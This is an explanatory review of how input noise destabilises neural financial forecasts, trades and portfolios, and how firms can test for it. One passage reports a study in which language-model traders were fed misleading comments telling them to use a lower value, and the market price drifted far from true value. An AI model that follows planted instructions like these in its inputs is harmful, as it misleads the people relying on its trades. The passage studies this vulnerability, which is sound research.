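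The limit can easily be too strict. For independent Gaussian inputs with a standard deviation of 1, the Poincaré inequality implies that a forecast's standard deviation cannot exceed its Lipschitz constant. A forecast with a standard deviation of 0.07% therefore needs a constant of at least 0.07, and at exactly 0.07 it must be a straight line. A limit of 0.02 would reduce the best possible R² from about 0.5% to 0.24%. A limit of 0.15 would allow some curvature but rule out the ripple above, whose steepest slope is 0.30.

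In practice, the product of the layers' Lipschitz limits usually far overstates the network's true Lipschitz constant. A limit on that product may therefore make the network much less sensitive to its inputs than intended, even if the limit looks generous, although training can partly adapt to it.

### Training on worst-case changes

Adversarial training replaces random noise with changes chosen to increase the model's loss. Each training step searches for such changes to the training examples with the weights fixed, then updates the weights using the changed examples.

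*Distributional Adversarial Attacks and Training in Deep Hedging* (He, Sutter and Gonon, 2025) applied adversarial training to networks that learn a trading policy instead of a forecast. For example, a bank that has sold an option can hold some of the underlying shares to offset changes in the option's value, and the network sets the number of shares each day. In the main experiment, the loss function was the average result in the worst outcomes.

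For each simulated price history Sₙ, the search takes 20 gradient steps towards a more harmful history Ŝₙ, subject to

((1/N) Σ d(Sₙ, Ŝₙ)ᵖ)^(1/p) ≤ δ

where d is the largest change to any price in the history. Because the limit applies to an average over all N histories, the search can change the most vulnerable ones a lot and the rest very little. The network then minimises a weighted sum of its losses on the original and changed histories.

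Changes of size δ = 0.1 to the input histories raised the loss of an ordinarily trained policy from 1.93 to 2.45, and changes of 0.5 raised it to about 8. A policy trained against changes of 0.1 had a loss of only 4.3 at δ = 0.5. Its loss on undisturbed histories was 1.98, about 3% higher than the ordinarily trained policy's.

The method also made policies trained on different samples much more alike. The table gives the average loss on a million new simulated histories, with the range across training samples in brackets.

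| Training histories | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 6.21 (4.74–10.62) | 2.86 (2.74–3.60) |
| 10,000 | 3.00 (2.81–3.18) | 2.55 (2.52–2.61) |
| 20,000 | 2.20 (2.13–2.23) | 2.11 (2.09–2.13) |
| 100,000 | 1.950 | 1.947 |

The benefit of adversarial training nearly disappears with plenty of data, which suggests that it mainly prevented overfitting. The size of the adversarial changes was also tuned on validation data, while the ordinary policies had no comparable tuned safeguard. Adversarial training took about ten times as much computation as ordinary training. A penalty on large weights, which takes less computation, might have achieved some of the same gain.

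The market tests used five large US companies. He et al. trained policies on price histories simulated from a model fitted to data up to early March 2020, then tested them on 300 real 30-day windows running to September 2021. Adversarial training reduced the loss for all five companies, from 0.327 to 0.189 for Microsoft and from 0.292 to 0.252 for Apple. But when the simulations already varied the price model's parameters to allow for uncertainty, adding adversarial training made the results slightly worse for all five. The windows overlap heavily and cover a single crash and recovery, so they amount to far fewer than 300 independent tests.

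These results may not carry over to return forecasts. In hedging, the price history fully determines the gain or loss. A return is mostly noise, and the search knows how that noise turned out on each training day. For a linear forecast whose inputs can each move by up to ε, the worst-case squared error is

(|r − f| + ε × (|s₁| + … + |sₙ|))²

With 100 independent inputs whose correct slopes are 0.007, and daily moves of 1%, raising a slope slightly from zero reduces the ordinary error in proportion to 0.007. It also increases the error added by worst-case input changes of size ε, in proportion to ε times the average absolute return, which is about 0.8%. Once ε reaches 0.007 / 0.8, or about 0.009 standard deviations, the best slopes are all zero and the forecast no longer depends on the inputs. Random noise of 0.1 standard deviations would reduce the slopes by only 1%.

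A gentler version penalises the largest change in the forecast instead of the largest error. In the same example, this reduces the slopes by 1% at ε = 0.01 and by half at ε = 0.1, but halving all the slopes does not change the sign-flip rate.

### Predicting a whole distribution

A network can also output the parameters of a distribution, such as its centre and width, instead of a single number. Training then minimises −log p(r), where p(r) is the probability density the network assigns to r, the return that followed.

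A fat-tailed distribution limits the effect of extreme returns on the weights. Under squared error, each observation pulls on the forecast in proportion to its error. Under a Student-t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, the pull is

4z / (3 + z²)

where z is the error divided by the distribution's scale. The pull peaks at z = 1.7 and then declines, so an error of 10 pulls less than an error of 1 (0.39 against 1). With a Student-t loss, the single rebound that cut the slope from 0.07 to 0.02 in the earlier regression would leave it at about 0.069.

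A fit that largely ignores rare losses may leave out the most important part of the data. If an asset gains 0.1% on 99 days and loses 15% on the hundredth, its average daily return is −0.05%, but such a fit gives a central estimate near +0.1%.

In *Heads, Not Backbones*, He and Zhang (2026) compared the form of the output with the design of the network. They combined four designs with three outputs: a single number, a Gaussian distribution, and a mixture of four Gaussians, which can have fatter tails than a single Gaussian. They added a Gaussian of fixed width to the single-number models after training. The main data were monthly S&P 500 returns from 1871 to 2023.

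They scored each predicted distribution by the continuous ranked probability score,

∫ (F(y) − 1[r ≤ y])² dy

where F(y) is the predicted chance of a return of at most y, and 1[r ≤ y] is 1 if the return was at most y and 0 otherwise. The table shows the average improvement over a baseline network with a single-number output. The VIX is an index of expected stock-market volatility.

| Output | S&P 500, monthly | S&P 500, daily | VIX, daily | Treasury yield, daily | Euro–dollar rate, daily |
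|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single number | −0.1% | 0.0% | −0.1% | −2.1% | 0.0% |
| Gaussian | +1.2% | +0.5% | −24.4% | −4.7% | −7.0% |
| Mixture | +3.6% | +1.0% | +3.8% | −0.6% | −0.1% |

On the monthly returns, changing the design of a network that predicts a single number changed its score by less than 1%, so the type of output mattered more on average than the design. Design made more difference when the network predicted a Gaussian, with scores varying by up to 5.1 percentage points between designs.

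However, the choice of output did not measurably improve the central forecast. A statistical test found no significant difference in squared error between any of the 12 combinations. Some of the gain in the distribution score probably comes from letting the width change over time, which the single-number models could not do. He and Zhang did not measure how far the forecasts moved after an input perturbation, so their results are more about how well the models describe risk than how steady the forecasts are.

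GARCH, a much older formula that updates volatility from recent squared returns, did better than the networks at short horizons. Combined with a mixture, it improved the one-month score by 12.9%, compared with 6.4% for the best network. But at six months it was 50.5% worse than the baseline, while the best network was 4.3% better.

The mixture also estimated the most extreme losses poorly. Compared with the single-number models, it scored 8.9% better at estimating the loss exceeded in 5% of months, but 7.2% worse at estimating the loss exceeded in 1% of months. The tails of a Gaussian mixture eventually thin out as quickly as those of its widest component.

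Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *DeepLévy*, used Lévy stable distributions, whose tails are fat enough to give them infinite variance. These distributions generally have no usable formula for p(r), but they do have one for the characteristic function Φ(τ), the average of e^(iτr) over the distribution. Training minimises a weighted average of

|Φ(τ) − e^(iτr)|²

over many values of τ. Both terms have a size of at most 1, so no single return can contribute more than 4 to the average, however extreme it is.

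The tests used hourly bitcoin returns, COVID-19 case counts and artificial data. The table compares DeepLévy with the strongest alternative, a network that predicts a mixture of Student-t distributions. Lower scores are better.

| Measure, averaged over the three datasets | DeepLévy | Student-t mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Score for the whole distribution | 0.293 | 0.266 |
| Score for the tails | 0.461 | 0.479 |
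| Outcomes within the 99.5% range | 97.6% | 96.5% |

DeepLévy was about 4% better in the tails and 10% worse overall. The tests favoured it, because Yang and colleagues chose real test periods with especially heavy tails and generated the artificial data from Lévy distributions. Stable distributions are also a doubtful choice for stocks because they make very large moves too likely. Their tail exponent is below 2, whereas that of stock returns is about 3.

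### Averaging several networks

An ensemble averages the forecasts of several models. If n models have errors with the same variance v, and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average error is

v × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If n models have errors with variance v and pairwise correlation ρ, the error variance of their average forecast is the sum of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances of ρv, divided by n², which simplifies to v[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]. Averaging ten models with uncorrelated errors reduces the variance to 10% of a single model's. With a correlation of 0.5, ten models reduce it only to 55%, and adding more models cannot bring it below 50%.

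"Error" here has to mean the distance from the best possible forecast. If a firm measures error against actual returns instead, the errors of almost any two reasonable models will have a correlation of about 0.999, because both models miss the same unpredictable part of the return.

Suppose networks that differ only in their random seed share a sampling error with a standard deviation of 0.09%, as in the earlier regression with 20 inputs. Suppose each seed also adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.05%. The correlation between two networks' errors is then 0.76. Averaging ten networks reduces the seed error to 0.016%, so two such ensembles agree closely. But the total error falls only from 0.103% to 0.091%, which is still larger than the typical 0.07% forecast.

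Training each network on a different sample reduces the error they share, but each network then trains on less data or on some of the data more than once. Ten networks also take ten times as much computation to train and run as one.

Averaging weights avoids having to run several networks. In *Resilient Neural Forecasting Systems*, Amazon researchers Bohlke-Schneider, Kapoor and Januschowski (2020) forecast the share of scheduled hours that warehouse staff would work. Weekly retraining reduced the error by 3.9%, but managers could not tell whether new data or randomness in training had changed a forecast. The team therefore averaged the weights of several of the best versions of the model into a single network.

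Over ten training runs, averaging the weights of different versions of a network reduced the gap between the highest and lowest attendance forecasts by 42.2%. Averaging the outputs of three networks with independent seed errors would have about the same effect. The result may not apply to financial returns, because attendance has strong seasonal patterns. The versions also have to be similar, because two separately trained networks can compute the same function with their units in a different order, and averaging their weights would then produce nonsense.

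### Standard errors for neural forecasts

A standard error estimates how much a forecast would change if the model had learned from a different sample of the same market. Liao, Neuhierl and colleagues (2025), in *The Uncertainty of Machine Learning Predictions in Asset Pricing*, proved that, in large samples, a neural network's forecast has the same standard error as a simpler regression on sine and cosine functions of the inputs. That regression has an exact formula, so a firm can forecast with the network and take the standard error from the regression:

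SE² = Σₜ (Σᵢ aᵢₜ eᵢₜ)²

Here eᵢₜ is the model's error for stock i in month t, and aᵢₜ is the weight the regression gives to that stock's return in today's forecast.

The formula adds up the errors within each month before squaring them, because stocks tend to rise and fall together. With 500 equally weighted stocks whose errors have a correlation of 0.2, treating the errors as independent would make the standard error ten times too small. Because of this correlation, adding stocks reduces the standard error much less than adding months does.

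Liao and colleagues also propose a retraining method. It multiplies all of a month's errors by the same random number, adds them to the fitted forecasts to create artificial returns, and trains the existing network on these returns for ten more passes through the data. Repeating this many times shows how much the forecasts vary. Starting from the trained weights saves a lot of computation, but it probably misses much of the variation between seeds.

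They then built portfolios of large US stocks from 1983 to 2021. For a single asset, the rule uses a margin based on the forecast's standard error, and a higher confidence level widens it. If the forecast is smaller than the margin, the rule takes no position. Otherwise, it subtracts the margin from the forecast before setting the position. The second and third columns are for the 500 largest companies with 20 years of history.

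| Confidence level | Stocks left out (median) | Annual return | Sharpe ratio, 500 largest | Sharpe ratio, 1,000 largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 0% | 30.4% | 1.15 | 1.16 |
| 25% | 39% | 18.9% | 1.19 | 1.38 |
| 50% | 71% | 10.7% | 1.24 | 1.46 |
| 75% | 90% | 4.7% | 1.11 | 0.95 |

Most of the fall in return comes from taking smaller positions, since risk fell too. A moderate margin improved the Sharpe ratio, but the widest one worsened it. The gains for the 500 largest companies are small given that a Sharpe ratio near 1, measured over 39 years, has a standard error of roughly 0.2. The differences between the portfolios are less uncertain than that because the portfolios overlap.

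The proof behind these standard errors excludes models with far more parameters than observations, such as the 12,000-feature model of market returns. It also assumes that the relation between inputs and returns stays the same, so a forecast with a small standard error can still be inaccurate when the market changes.

In *Robust Stock Index Return Predictions Using Deep Learning*, Jagannathan, Liao and Neuhierl handle change over time by training a separate network on each month's cross-section of stocks. This needs less history than pooling many years, but the forecast can lose its predictive power in some periods. They propose using standard errors to balance the monthly forecast against one from pooled data. If both forecasts were unbiased and their errors were independent, the most accurate combination would weight each in proportion to 1/SE², so a forecast with twice the standard error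 would get a quarter as much weight.

### Making no forecast when confidence is low

Abstaining improves accuracy on the remaining cases if the model's more confident forecasts are also more accurate. Even then, the possible gain is modest when forecasting returns. A well-calibrated model with an R² of 0.5% predicts the direction correctly about 52% of the time, which rises to about 57% if it acts only on the 5% of forecasts with the largest magnitude.

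Nabar and Shroff (2023), in *Conservative Predictions on Noisy Financial Data*, tested abstention on five-minute prices of Indian shares. Their models sorted the return over the next ten intervals into five classes of roughly equal size, so guessing would be right about 20% of the time. They measured confidence by the Gini impurity of the predicted probabilities,

1 − (p₁² + … + p₅²)

which is 0 when the model is certain and 0.8 when all classes are equally likely. A model abstained when this exceeded 0.5. A second model, trained only on the cases the first had declined, then tried the remaining cases, followed by a third. The table shows the results on days that were not in the training data. The decision trees use gradual splits, so that they can be trained like networks.

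| Model | Accuracy, all cases | Accuracy, kept cases | Share of cases kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, depth 6 | 27.3% | 37.5% | 4.6% |
| Decision tree, depth 4 | 26.5% | 47.5% | 2.2% |
| Network, 3 hidden layers | 25.0% | 33.5% | 5.5% |
| Network, 4 hidden layers | 24.3% | 46.1% | 4.6% |

Accuracy rose by 8 to 22 percentage points, but the models abstained on at least 94% of cases. They were also overconfident. An impurity of 0.5 or less means that a model gave its most likely class a probability of at least 50%, yet every model was right on less than half of the cases it kept. On the training data, accuracy on the kept cases was about 80%.

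Nabar and Shroff also scored each recommended trade from −2 to +2, based on the class its return fell into. For the depth-6 tree, abstaining raised the average score per trade from 0.33 to 0.72 but cut the total from 4,840 to 574. Abstention is therefore better suited to a trader whose individual trades are costly or risky than to one who can spread money over thousands of small bets.

A confidence threshold makes noise less likely to reverse the direction of the forecasts a model acts on, but noise can still change which forecasts pass the threshold. If a model acts on the largest 5% of its forecasts, noise one-tenth as large as the forecast spread almost never reverses one of them. It pushes about one in twelve below the threshold and a similar number of others above it.

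Abstention can also fail when the data become noisier after training. In a further test on artificial prices, Nabar and Shroff trained models on clean data and tested them on noisy data. Accuracy fell to about 33% for the networks and 38% for the trees, and abstaining did not improve it because the models' confidence stayed high.

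## How unstable forecasts change trades and portfolios

A simple trading rule buys a share when its forecast return is positive and shorts it when the forecast is negative. Under this rule, a fall in the forecast from +0.001% to −0.001% triggers the same trade as a fall from +1% to −1%.

### Trading on the sign of a forecast

Suppose the correct forecast stays positive for a whole year, but input errors reverse its sign on 15% of days, independently from one day to the next. The position changes whenever exactly one of two consecutive days has the wrong sign, which has a probability of

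2 × 0.15 × 0.85 = 25.5%

Each change sells the unit held and shorts another, so it trades two units. With 250 trading days and a cost of 0.05% per unit, the unnecessary trades cost

250 × 0.255 × 2 × 0.05% ≈ 6.4%

of capital a year.

This figure is somewhat high because noise mostly reverses forecasts that are already close to zero. If the forecasts are Gaussian and change slowly, and the noise is half as large as their spread, the average sign-flip rate is still about 15%, but the noise changes the position on only about 20% of days, which costs about 5% a year.

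These trades cost more than the wrong positions do. With an R² of 0.5% and daily moves of 1%, a trader who always followed the sign of the correct forecast would earn about 14% a year before costs. Wrong positions caused by the noise reduce that to about 12.6%, a loss of only 1.5 percentage points.

Noise adds these trading costs only when the correct forecast changes slowly. If the forecast's sign is random from day to day, the rule already reverses its position on half of all days, and noise doesn't make reversals more frequent.

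A firm can avoid most of the unnecessary trades by reversing its position only on a strong forecast. Suppose the correct forecast is +0.05% and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.035%. The simple rule changes position about 35 times a year. A rule that reverses only when the forecast passes 0.05% in the opposite direction does so about once a year. However, the second rule reacts later when the correct forecast changes. If the correct forecast falls to −0.03%, this rule takes three or four days on average to reverse.

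### How an optimiser enlarges small differences

Many investors use forecasts to set the size of each holding as well as its direction. The classic method is mean-variance optimisation, which chooses the portfolio weights w that maximise

w·μ − (γ/2) × w·Σw

where μ is the list of forecast returns (above the return on cash), Σ is the covariance matrix of the assets, and γ is the investor's risk aversion. Without limits on borrowing or shorting, the best weights are w = Σ⁻¹μ / γ.

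For two assets with the same volatility σ and a correlation of ρ, let m be the average of the two forecasts and d half the difference between them. The weights are then

m / (γσ²(1 + ρ)) ± d / (γσ²(1 − ρ))

With a volatility of 20%, a correlation of 0.95, a risk aversion of 3 and two forecasts of 5%, d is zero and each weight is 0.05 / (3 × 0.04 × 1.95), or 21%. The rest stays in cash. If the forecasts change to 5.5% and 4.5%, d is 0.5% and the second term becomes 0.005 / (3 × 0.04 × 0.05), or 83%. The weights are now 105% and −62%.

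The correlation causes most of this jump. When two assets are nearly identical, buying one and shorting the other appears to earn the difference in forecasts at little risk, so the optimiser takes a large position.

| Correlation | Each weight with equal forecasts | Weights with forecasts of 5.5% and 4.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42% | 46% and 38% |
| 0.5 | 28% | 36% and 19% |
| 0.9 | 22% | 64% and −20% |
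| 0.95 | 21% | 105% and −62% |

A difference of one percentage point is well within the error of any realistic forecast. The yearly returns of two such assets typically differ by 6.3 points, so even with 40 years of data, the estimated difference between their average returns would have a standard error of 1 point.

Michaud (1989), in *The Markowitz Optimization Enigma*, wrote that optimisers tend to maximise the effects of input errors, and warned that the results can be worse than equal weighting. Best and Grauer (1991), in *On the Sensitivity of Mean-Variance-Efficient Portfolios to Changes in Asset Means*, studied portfolios in which short selling was not allowed. They found that a surprisingly small increase in one asset's expected return removed half the securities from the portfolio but hardly changed the portfolio's expected return and risk.

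The two-asset example shows how both can be true. If the investor can't short, the second asset drops out once the forecasts reach 5.13% and 4.87%. At 5.5% and 4.5%, the investor holds 46% in the first asset and none in the second. If the true expected return of both assets is 5%, the portfolio's expected return is 2.3% instead of 2.1%, and its volatility is 9.2% instead of 8.4%, so replacing one asset with a near-copy does little harm. With shorting, the expected return stays at 2.1% but the volatility rises to 10.0%.

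Trading costs add to the harm. Suppose the forecasts alternate every month between 5% for both assets and the unequal pair. An investor who is allowed to short then trades 167% of capital each month. At 0.05% of the amount traded, that costs 1% of capital a year, almost half the expected return. Without shorting, the cost is about 0.3% a year.

Investment researchers still disagree about how serious the problem is. Kritzman (2006) dismissed talk of "error maximization" as hype, and Michaud (2019) replied in a comment on that paper. *In Defense of Portfolio Optimization* (Allen, Lizieri and Satchell, 2019) reports that investors with modest forecasting ability benefit substantially from the mean-variance approach, even after trading costs. This result depends on the investor having that ability, which is hard to establish when R² is below 1%.

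One remedy is to move the forecasts towards their average before optimising. Halving their distance from it changes the weights in the example from 105% and −62% to 63% and −20%. Multiplying both forecasts by the same number would only scale the portfolio up or down. *Massaging Mean-Variance Inputs* tested three ways of moving forecasts closer together, using national stock, bond and cash indexes in the 1980s. All three gave higher average returns with less variance than the unadjusted forecasts.

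### A trading test with noisy inputs

*Tabular Deep Learning for Algorithmic Trading* (Le Grice, 2026) measures how input noise affects the profit of a stock-picking strategy. The strategy combines XGBoost, a model that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, with TabNet, a neural network designed for tables of data. Each model estimates the chance that a share's next-day return will be in the top or bottom tenth. The strategy averages the two models' rankings, buys the six highest-ranked shares and shorts the six that rank highest for a fall.

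Le Grice trained the models on data from about 300 large US companies from 2015 to 2024 and tested the strategy on data from 2025, with a cost of 0.022% per trade. Le Grice then added Gaussian noise to the inputs, scaled to each input's standard deviation, using 20 random seeds. Maximum drawdown is the largest fall in the portfolio's value from an earlier peak.

| Noise, as a share of each input's standard deviation | Return | Sharpe ratio | Maximum drawdown |
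|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3% | 2.44 | 7.8% |
| 0.05 | 25.2% | 1.13 | 7.5% |
| 0.10 | 34.4% | 1.53 | 9.0% |
| 0.20 | 2.7% | 0.04 | 14.2% |
| 0.50 | 6.7% | 0.26 | 9.8% |
| Inputs replaced by noise | −8.2% | −1.44 | 8.5% |

Le Grice concludes that the strategy tolerates realistic noise and collapses only at a noise level of 0.20, but the return had already halved at the lowest level. The distribution of predicted probabilities had barely changed at that level, but comparing overall distributions doesn't show whether two shares have swapped ranks, and the strategy depends on which shares rank highest. If 300 shares have Gaussian scores, for example, noise half as large as the spread of the scores replaces two or three of the top six.

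Most of the loss must come from holding less profitable shares rather than from extra trading. Even replacing every holding every day would cost only about 11% of capital a year at Le Grice's rate, but the return fell by 26 percentage points.

Some of the fall may also be a return to a more typical result, because the original 51% probably included some luck that a slightly different selection of shares would not have had. The same strategy earned 6%, 4% and 26% in the three years used to choose its settings, and 26% in 2025 when it held ten shares on each side instead of six.

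The order of the results is also uncertain. Returns were higher at a noise level of 0.10 than at 0.05, and higher at 0.50 than at 0.20, which suggests a lot of random variation. Le Grice reports only one figure for each level, not the spread across seeds.

The returns are overstated because the company list comes from the end of the period, which leaves out firms that had dropped out of the index, and because the costs exclude fees for borrowing shares to short. The test also can't separate TabNet's response to noise from that of the decision trees. Le Grice expects real data failures to be more damaging than Gaussian noise, because a change in a vendor's format may corrupt a few inputs without triggering any warning.

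### Training on portfolio results

Ordinary training penalises forecast errors by their size, whatever they do to the portfolio. For a mean-variance investor, a set of forecast errors e reduces the risk-adjusted return by

e·Σ⁻¹e / (2γ)

In the two-asset example, raising one forecast by 0.5 points and lowering the other by the same amount costs 0.42% a year. Raising both by 0.5 points costs only 0.011%, although the squared forecast error is the same.

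Decision-focused training minimises the loss from the decision based on a forecast, rather than the forecast error. According to *The Decision Geometry of Covariance Estimation for the Global Minimum-Variance Portfolio* (2026), earlier research found that this biases the forecasts and increases their squared error but improves the portfolio.

Hwang and Zohren (2025), in *Signature-Informed Transformer for Asset Allocation*, went further and trained a network without any forecast target. The network gives each share j a score sⱼ, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into portfolio weights:

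wⱼ = exp(sⱼ / τ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ / τ)

The weights are all positive and add up to 1. A larger τ spreads the money more evenly. Training minimises the conditional value at risk, which is the average loss in the worst outcomes.

They compared this network with eight forecasting networks that minimised squared error and passed their forecasts to an optimiser. The training data ran from 2000 to 2016 and the test data from 2020 to 2024. The table shows Sharpe ratios for two groups of large US companies, with the standard deviation across training runs.

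| Method | 40 companies | 50 companies |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on portfolio losses | 0.67 ± 0.06 | 0.77 ± 0.06 |
| Equal weights | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| RFormer forecasts, then optimiser | 0.49 ± 0.14 | 0.53 ± 0.25 |
| TimesNet forecasts, then optimiser | 0.36 ± 0.08 | 0.31 ± 0.34 |

Even RFormer, the best of the eight forecasting networks, did worse than an equal-weight portfolio. When Hwang and Zohren trained the same eight designs on portfolio losses instead, their Sharpe ratios improved. Their advantage over equal weights is less certain, because a Sharpe ratio measured over five years has a standard error of about 0.45. A gain of 0.1 to 0.2 could therefore be chance, even between overlapping portfolios.

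The new network's results also varied less between training runs than those of most of the forecasters. The softmax formula probably contributes, because with 40 roughly equal holdings and τ = 1.3, raising one score by 0.1 moves that share's weight only from 2.5% to 2.7%. But the formula doesn't guarantee steady weights, since training can make the scores arbitrarily large and sensitive to the inputs. The main experiments vary the training run without disturbing the inputs, so they are evidence only of stability under retraining.

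In *Decision-Induced Ranking Explains Prediction Inflation and Excessive Turnover in SPO-Based Portfolio Optimization*, Wang and Hasuike (2026) show that training on decisions can leave the problem in place. They trained a linear model to reduce regret, the difference between the best possible portfolio's result and the chosen portfolio's. An optimiser then set the portfolio weights each month from 2020 to 2026, using either the Dow Jones companies or one of two groups of exchange-traded funds.

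Average monthly turnover, the share of the portfolio replaced each month, was between 84% and 96%. Training the same model on forecast error gave about the same turnover, and increasing the optimiser's risk aversion barely reduced it. The forecasts also varied far more than actual returns.

The optimiser's trading costs may explain this. Each unit traded cost 0.5%, so selling one asset to buy another was worthwhile, ignoring risk, only if their forecast returns differed by more than 1 percentage point. Ordinary monthly forecasts would often differ by less. Regret depends on the portfolio chosen, not on whether the forecasts are realistic, so training to reduce regret can enlarge the differences until they easily exceed 1 percentage point.

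Moving only 10% of the way towards the new target each month reduced turnover to between 8% and 10%. It also raised the Sharpe ratio for the Dow companies from 0.07 to 0.61 at one risk setting. After a year or two, the portfolio is roughly an average of many past targets, so it is much more diversified than any one of them. Wang and Hasuike didn't compare it with an equally weighted portfolio, so the gain may come from diversification rather than the forecasts.

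Other results for decision-focused training are more favourable. *Smart Predict--then--Optimize Paradigm for Portfolio Optimization in Real Markets* (2026) reports better performance than forecasting first, particularly in falling markets. But training on decisions alone can be unstable. *Decision-focused Sparse Tangent Portfolio Optimization* (2026) notes that the gradients can be noisy or close to zero, and adds ordinary forecast error to the training objective to steady them.

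### When many investors share a model

If 100 funds use different models and each fund's forecast has the wrong sign on 15% of days, independently of the others, about 15 funds are wrong on a typical day, give or take four. Their mistaken orders are a small and fairly constant part of the market. If all 100 use the same model and data feed, they are all correct on 85% of days and all wrong on the rest. The average number of mistaken funds is the same, but their mistaken orders arrive on the same days.

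*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) studies this with language models as traders. It splits each trader's action into a response to the gap between price and true value, and a remainder. The variance of the average remainder follows the ensemble formula, so adding traders averages out the independent part of the remainders but not the part they share.

The shared part, estimated by giving seven language models 64 market scenarios, came to about half of a single model's variance. The remaining variation was more strongly correlated between more capable models, and whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. Using several providers may therefore give less protection than it seems to. This evidence is weaker than the reported significance suggests, because the 21 pairs all come from the same seven models.

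The team then simulated a market with one asset, whose true value started at 100, jumped to 120 and later fell to 90. Some traders were copies of one language model, and the rest bought and sold at random. Each copy received a noisy estimate of the true value. Net buying raised the price and net selling lowered it, in proportion to the orders per trader.

With accurate estimates, the price stayed closer to the asset's true value as language models replaced random traders. In another experiment, each trader also received eight comments every round, all claiming that the estimate was 25–30% too high. When every trader was a language model, the average gap between price and true value was five to seven times as large as with random traders alone. Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded in the right direction only 42% of the time.

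These results come from three to five runs per setting, with models that are no longer the newest. The misleading comments were also a large error, an instruction to the traders to use a lower value, so the experiment doesn't measure how small input errors affect neural forecasters. An error in a data feed that everyone uses wouldn't average out with neural forecasters either.

It is unclear whether real traders who use AI models act alike. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* describes Federal Reserve experiments in which language models followed the crowd less than people did. None of the studies it reviews recorded coordination between firms in a live market.

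### When forecasts change the prices that others use

Even firms with different models affect each other, because one firm's trades move prices that other firms use as inputs to their forecasts. *The opposing informational effects of AI trading* (Shimao, 2026) analyzes how this changes the information in prices. In its model, all investors see the same public record, and each has an imperfect private clue about the asset's value. Better AI extracts more from the public record. Investors compete, and random trades partly hide what the investors know.

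In the simplest version, an investor's position changes by

β / (γv)

for each unit of change in the private clue, at a given price. Here β is the clue's effect on the forecast, γ is risk aversion and v is the remaining uncertainty. Better analysis of public data reduces β, because the clue adds less to what the investor already knows. It also reduces v, which encourages larger positions. Shimao proves that, under the model's assumptions, the fall in β outweighs the fall in v when investors first adopt the better AI. They therefore trade less on private clues, and prices reveal less of them.

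At the same time, investors who couldn't do the AI's analysis themselves can learn some of it from prices. Shimao tested both effects in simulated markets where neural networks forecast dividends and traded. As more investors adopted larger networks, the forecasting benefit of seeing the price rose by 12.4% for an observer with a small network and fell by 6.8% for one with a large network. The gain from upgrading to the larger network fell by 44%.

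In Shimao's study, after some investors upgraded, the others' retraining on the changed prices caused much of the further loss of private information. When each round of retraining used fresh data, the networks' coefficients kept drifting instead of settling. A firm's model can thus become outdated because other firms update theirs, even if the underlying economy stays the same. The neural results are averages over only three seeds, and Shimao didn't test errors in the inputs.

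### Zillow's losses from home-price forecasts

Zillow, a US property website, bought homes from owners and resold them. In November 2021, Zillow Group (2021) announced that it would close this business and cut about a quarter of its staff. It wrote down the value of its homes by about $304 million because it had bought them in the third quarter for more than it now expected to sell them for. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter. Michigan Public (2021) reported that Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter and sold 3,032. The write-down averaged about $31,000 per home bought that quarter.

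Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, said home prices had proved far less predictable than the company expected. If every valuation is too high for the same reason, buying more homes doesn't average out the error, just as adding traders doesn't remove an error they all share.

Even independent errors can cause losses when sellers choose which offers to accept. Suppose a company offers to buy homes at its own valuations, which are right on average but have Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of 5%. If owners accept only offers above the true value, the company overpays by an average of 4% on the homes it buys. A portfolio optimiser has a similar bias, because it gives the most money to the assets whose returns the model has overestimated most.

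Zillow's losses are evidence of forecast error, but not of sensitivity to small changes in the inputs. A stable model could have made the same mistake if it had missed a change in the housing market. Attributing the losses to input sensitivity would require rerunning the valuations with slightly different data and showing that the offers would have changed substantially. Zillow's announcement does not include this comparison.

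## Testing a forecasting model before relying on it

Before trading on a return model, a firm can rerun its forecasts on slightly altered data and compare them with the originals, a comparison missing from Zillow's announcement. The test needs data that the model was not trained on. The firm should also decide in advance which results it would accept, because a bad result is easy to excuse afterwards.

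### Disturbing the data realistically

The size of the input perturbation largely determines how many forecasts change sign, so it should come from measured errors instead of a round figure such as a tenth of a standard deviation. A firm can measure errors by comparing two vendors' returns for the same shares and days. If the vendors' errors are independent and equally large, each vendor's error has a standard deviation of

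(standard deviation of the difference) / √2

A difference of 0.03 percentage points therefore implies an error of about 0.02 points in each feed.

Gaussian noise of that size would still poorly imitate the differences between vendors, who usually agree on most prices and differ widely on a few. It is better to pick a past day at random, take all the vendor differences from that day, and add them to the raw data for the test day. The usual software then prepares the inputs from the altered data, so the errors reach the network in realistic combinations.

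*Black-box model risk in finance* (Cohen, Snow and Szpruch, 2021) also suggests comparing a model's results on different but similar datasets to judge how stable it is. The paper describes errors that this comparison can miss, such as old quotes recorded as live ones. If two data vendors copy the same wrong price from an exchange, their data will match and the comparison won't show the error. It also can't reveal a type of failure that has never happened, although a firm can imitate some failures by repeating yesterday's value, leaving an input blank or moving a decimal point.

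### Counting changed forecasts and trades

The firm then compares each forecast from the original data with the forecast from the disturbed data. It records the sign-flip rate, the typical change in the forecast relative to the forecast spread, and the extra trading. It has to run its actual trading rule to measure the extra trading, because many changed forecasts lead to the same trade.

If the true flip rate is 3%, the standard error of the estimate is 1.1 percentage points with 250 independent forecasts and 0.5 points with 1,000. Disturbing the inputs for the same 250 days a hundred times gives a better estimate for those days but adds no information about other market conditions.

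The acceptable flip rate depends on how the firm uses the forecast. If the correct position stays the same all year, as in the earlier trading example, a flip rate of p with n trading decisions a year and a cost of c per unit traded leads to unnecessary trades that cost

4nc × p(1 − p)

of capital a year. The table shows the flip rate at which this reaches 1%.

| Trading decisions | Cost per unit traded | Flip rate that costs 1% a year |
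|---|---|---|
| Daily | 0.05% | 2% |
| Daily | 0.01% | 11% |
| Weekly | 0.05% | 11% |
| Monthly | 0.05% | None (the cost never exceeds 0.6%) |

An investor who trades monthly may still reject a model whose forecasts often change sign, because they would often hold the wrong position. Volatility forecasts are always positive, so the size of the change matters instead. For example, a fund that sets its positions in inverse proportion to forecast volatility will hold 11% too much if the forecast is 10% too low.

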